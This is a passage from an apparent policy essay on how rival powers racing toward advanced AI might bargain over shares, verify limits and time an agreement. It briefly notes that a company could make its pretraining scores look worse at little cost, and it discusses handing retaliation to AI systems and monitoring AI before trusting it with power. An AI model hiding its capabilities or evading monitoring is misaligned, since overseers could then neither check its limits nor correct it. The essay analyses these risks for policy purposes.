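A winner might not be very tempted to break its word. With logarithmic utility, the difference in utility between losing and winning is 4, and a winner that had promised half would gain only 0.3 by taking everything. If the deal instead let the winner keep 9,500 units and gave the loser about 500, breaking the promise would gain the winner just 0.02, while keeping it would be worth 2.7 to the loser. A slight desire to keep its word, or a slight fear of unrest at home, might be enough to make the winner honour the deal. The caution that makes a country want insurance therefore also reduces the utility it would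 lose by honouring the deal. But this helps only if the winner has some reason to honour it, and a government that wants to spread an ideology may find the last 500 units as desirable as the first.

An unreliable promise can only help two countries if both keep racing as hard as before, but it becomes dangerous if one relies on it and slows down. Suppose a country that keeps its side of an even split ends up with 1 unit if its rival cheats. If the alternative is a race at even odds, the country should sign only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 46 per cent with logarithmic utility, or 29 per cent with square-root utility.

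#### Growing in step

Forethought first suggests that the two powers grow at the same rate, so that neither gets far enough ahead to dominate. If one cheats a little, the other can retaliate a little, so both have a reason to cooperate as long as they care enough about the future. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly relied on satellites and inspections. One of them limited defences against missiles, because a country that could protect itself from retaliation would have been freer to attack.

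Suppose a country that makes a sudden bid for dominance and fails is left with 1 unit. The bid is worth making only if its chance of success is above the figure in the last column of the table, which is 92 per cent with logarithmic utility and 70 per cent with square-root utility. Those are fairly high thresholds for a single attempt, but the balance has to hold for a long time. If each year brought a 2 per cent chance of an invention that would let one side succeed almost surely, the chance of at least one such invention within fifty years would be about 64 per cent.

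A balance also leaves several powers able to do enormous damage. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a weapon that could destroy humanity and would be cheap and easy to build once invented. They thought this might be a reason to prefer that one actor gain a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. Anyone convinced by this argument will see balanced growth as part of the danger, but most governments would presumably be convinced only if they expected to be the actor with the advantage.

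#### Checking and enforcing

Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot measure a model's capabilities that way. Counting the chips in a data centre would be of limited use if a company can train a leading model with relatively little computing power. If Kaplan is right, a company could also make its pretraining score look worse while losing almost nothing. Rivals could inspect each other's laboratories, but they would learn valuable secrets in the process. Forethought hopes that AI will make it possible to verify compliance without revealing such secrets.

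It also suggests that AI could enforce the terms. Each country might hand some decisions to an AI system built to retaliate against cheating even if its government no longer wanted to, or install a system that could damage the country itself if it broke the deal. The two countries could also build a joint force under AI control, or merge some of their functions, as European countries did with trade policy and later with currency.

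These mechanisms could, in principle, bind a party that had already won, which no court or treaty body could do. But each side would have to be sure that the other's system would act as promised and that neither system would do something worse. That requires being able to understand and monitor AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic want to achieve before they go further. The countries would therefore need AI they could trust with enormous power to make a safe agreement about building it. A joint force would also be an extremely valuable target for anyone who could corrupt it.

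Renegotiating in stages suits some agreements much better than others. A limit on AI capability should change as people learn what the measures miss, so it makes little sense to fix it for fifty years. A deal to share power is less suited to renegotiation because it has to hold even after the parties learn that one of them is ahead.

Private deals have a legal problem instead, because common-law courts generally will not let people sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist. Someone who promised a tenth of whatever share of the stars a government might one day give him could probably back out of the promise.

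### Who is missing from the bargain

Two governments can reach agreement much more easily than two hundred, because fewer of them can hold out for better terms. In Buchanan and Tullock's language, a deal between the United States and China would have low decision costs for the two of them but might impose very high external costs on everyone else.

The two powers could include other countries and still keep most of the surplus from their deal. They start with 10 units each, and at even odds the deal produces a surplus of 9,800. Guaranteeing 10 units to each of 190 other countries would take 1,900 of that and leave 7,900. If weak states do not get even this much, it will be because they have nothing to bargain with, as Buchanan's 1975 theory would predict. Some might have a little leverage as suppliers of chips, energy or minerals, and they would do better to use it before AI makes them easier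 to replace.

The capability limits raise the same problem. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt the limits, although, as Constantin reports, OpenAI also said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a text introducing its work on AI futures, OpenAI described the right balance of power as one in which no small group can dominate the rest. A handful of companies setting limits for themselves would not create that balance, even if the limits were good. But the companies could start much sooner than a conference of every government, and people outside them would benefit from any limit that prevented a disaster.

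People not yet born cannot negotiate. A veil of uncertainty would not protect them much either, because a division of the stars would affect people living long after today's negotiators had died. Some negotiators will care about their descendants, as Mason and Sherman did at Philadelphia, but an expiry date on the agreement or a cap on what anyone can promise away would protect future people better than relying on that concern.

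Some AI systems may also have interests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings among the questions societies should start working on early, and Bostrom and colleagues warned that fierce competition could erode any protection for artificial minds. Nobody has settled whether such minds will exist or what they would want. But if they do exist, an agreement that divides all resources among people could decide how they live without anyone representing them. Human negotiators know that they are not AI systems, so uncertainty about their own future would not make them impartial between people and AI systems.

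### Signing now or waiting

Evidence that could reduce the uncertainty is arriving quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 models. The models' errors in predicting text fell by about 0.022 a year on OpenAI's scale from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the change might come partly from how OpenAI took its measurements, but Mowshowitz doubted this.

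Faster progress does not necessarily make the winner easier to predict. Those scores had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models released almost three years apart, so someone extrapolating from them would have missed the jump that followed. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself. Such a burst could change which companies lead if anyone can make the key discovery, but an early lead will tend to grow if the company with the best AI is the most likely to make it.

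Other companies cannot check whether OpenAI is keeping to a limit unless it publishes its scores, but, as Pachocki acknowledged, the scores also show competitors where OpenAI stands. Hirshleifer's farmers would have wanted to sign an agreement before learning that kind of information. For now the scores show each company's own progress better than its rank, because companies use different data and divide up text differently. Mowshowitz thinks that is good enough to begin with. A common scale would make a shared limit much easier to enforce, but it would also let everyone see who was ahead.

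One argument for agreeing early is that negotiations are slow. Governments took twelve years to turn their 1970 declaration on the seabed into a convention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and at that pace a twelve-year negotiation would span well over a century's worth of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about hasty decisions. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, leaders would have had only 31 hours to resolve it.

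But people may know too little to choose a good rule now. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If a government cannot tell what a model with a given score could do, it cannot tell what harms a limit at that score would prevent or what benefits would be lost.

Deep uncertainty is less of an obstacle to a deal about shares. If each country knows only that its chance of winning is between 30 and 70 per cent, and judges the race by the lower figure, the race is worth 16 units to it instead of 100, which makes a guaranteed share even more attractive. But the country has to believe the guarantee, because otherwise it still doesn't know what it will get.

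For that reason, how reliable a deal is may matter more than how early the parties sign it. Suppose two countries have even odds of winning a race today, and a deal to split the gains evenly has only one chance in ten of holding. If it fails, they race. With logarithmic utility, signing that deal is worth about 148 units to each. Suppose instead they wait until better monitoring gives a deal nine chances in ten of holding, by which time one side, equally likely to be either, has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If they then divide the surplus equally, the leader gets 6,989 units and the other 3,011, and waiting is worth about 3,100 units to each country today. A deal signed today that was equally reliable would be worth about 3,400. The veil is therefore worth about 300 units to each country in this example, and reliable enforcement about ten times as much.

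Somebody might win while the countries wait, but in this example the chance of that would have to be about 89 per cent before the weak promise became the better choice. The countries could also sign a weak promise now and strengthen it later, provided that neither relaxes its precautions too soon. A side whose chance of winning had risen to 90 per cent would still prefer the original even split to a race, though it would probably ask for more. Until a promise can hold, the countries have more to gain from working on inspection and monitoring than from haggling over their shares.
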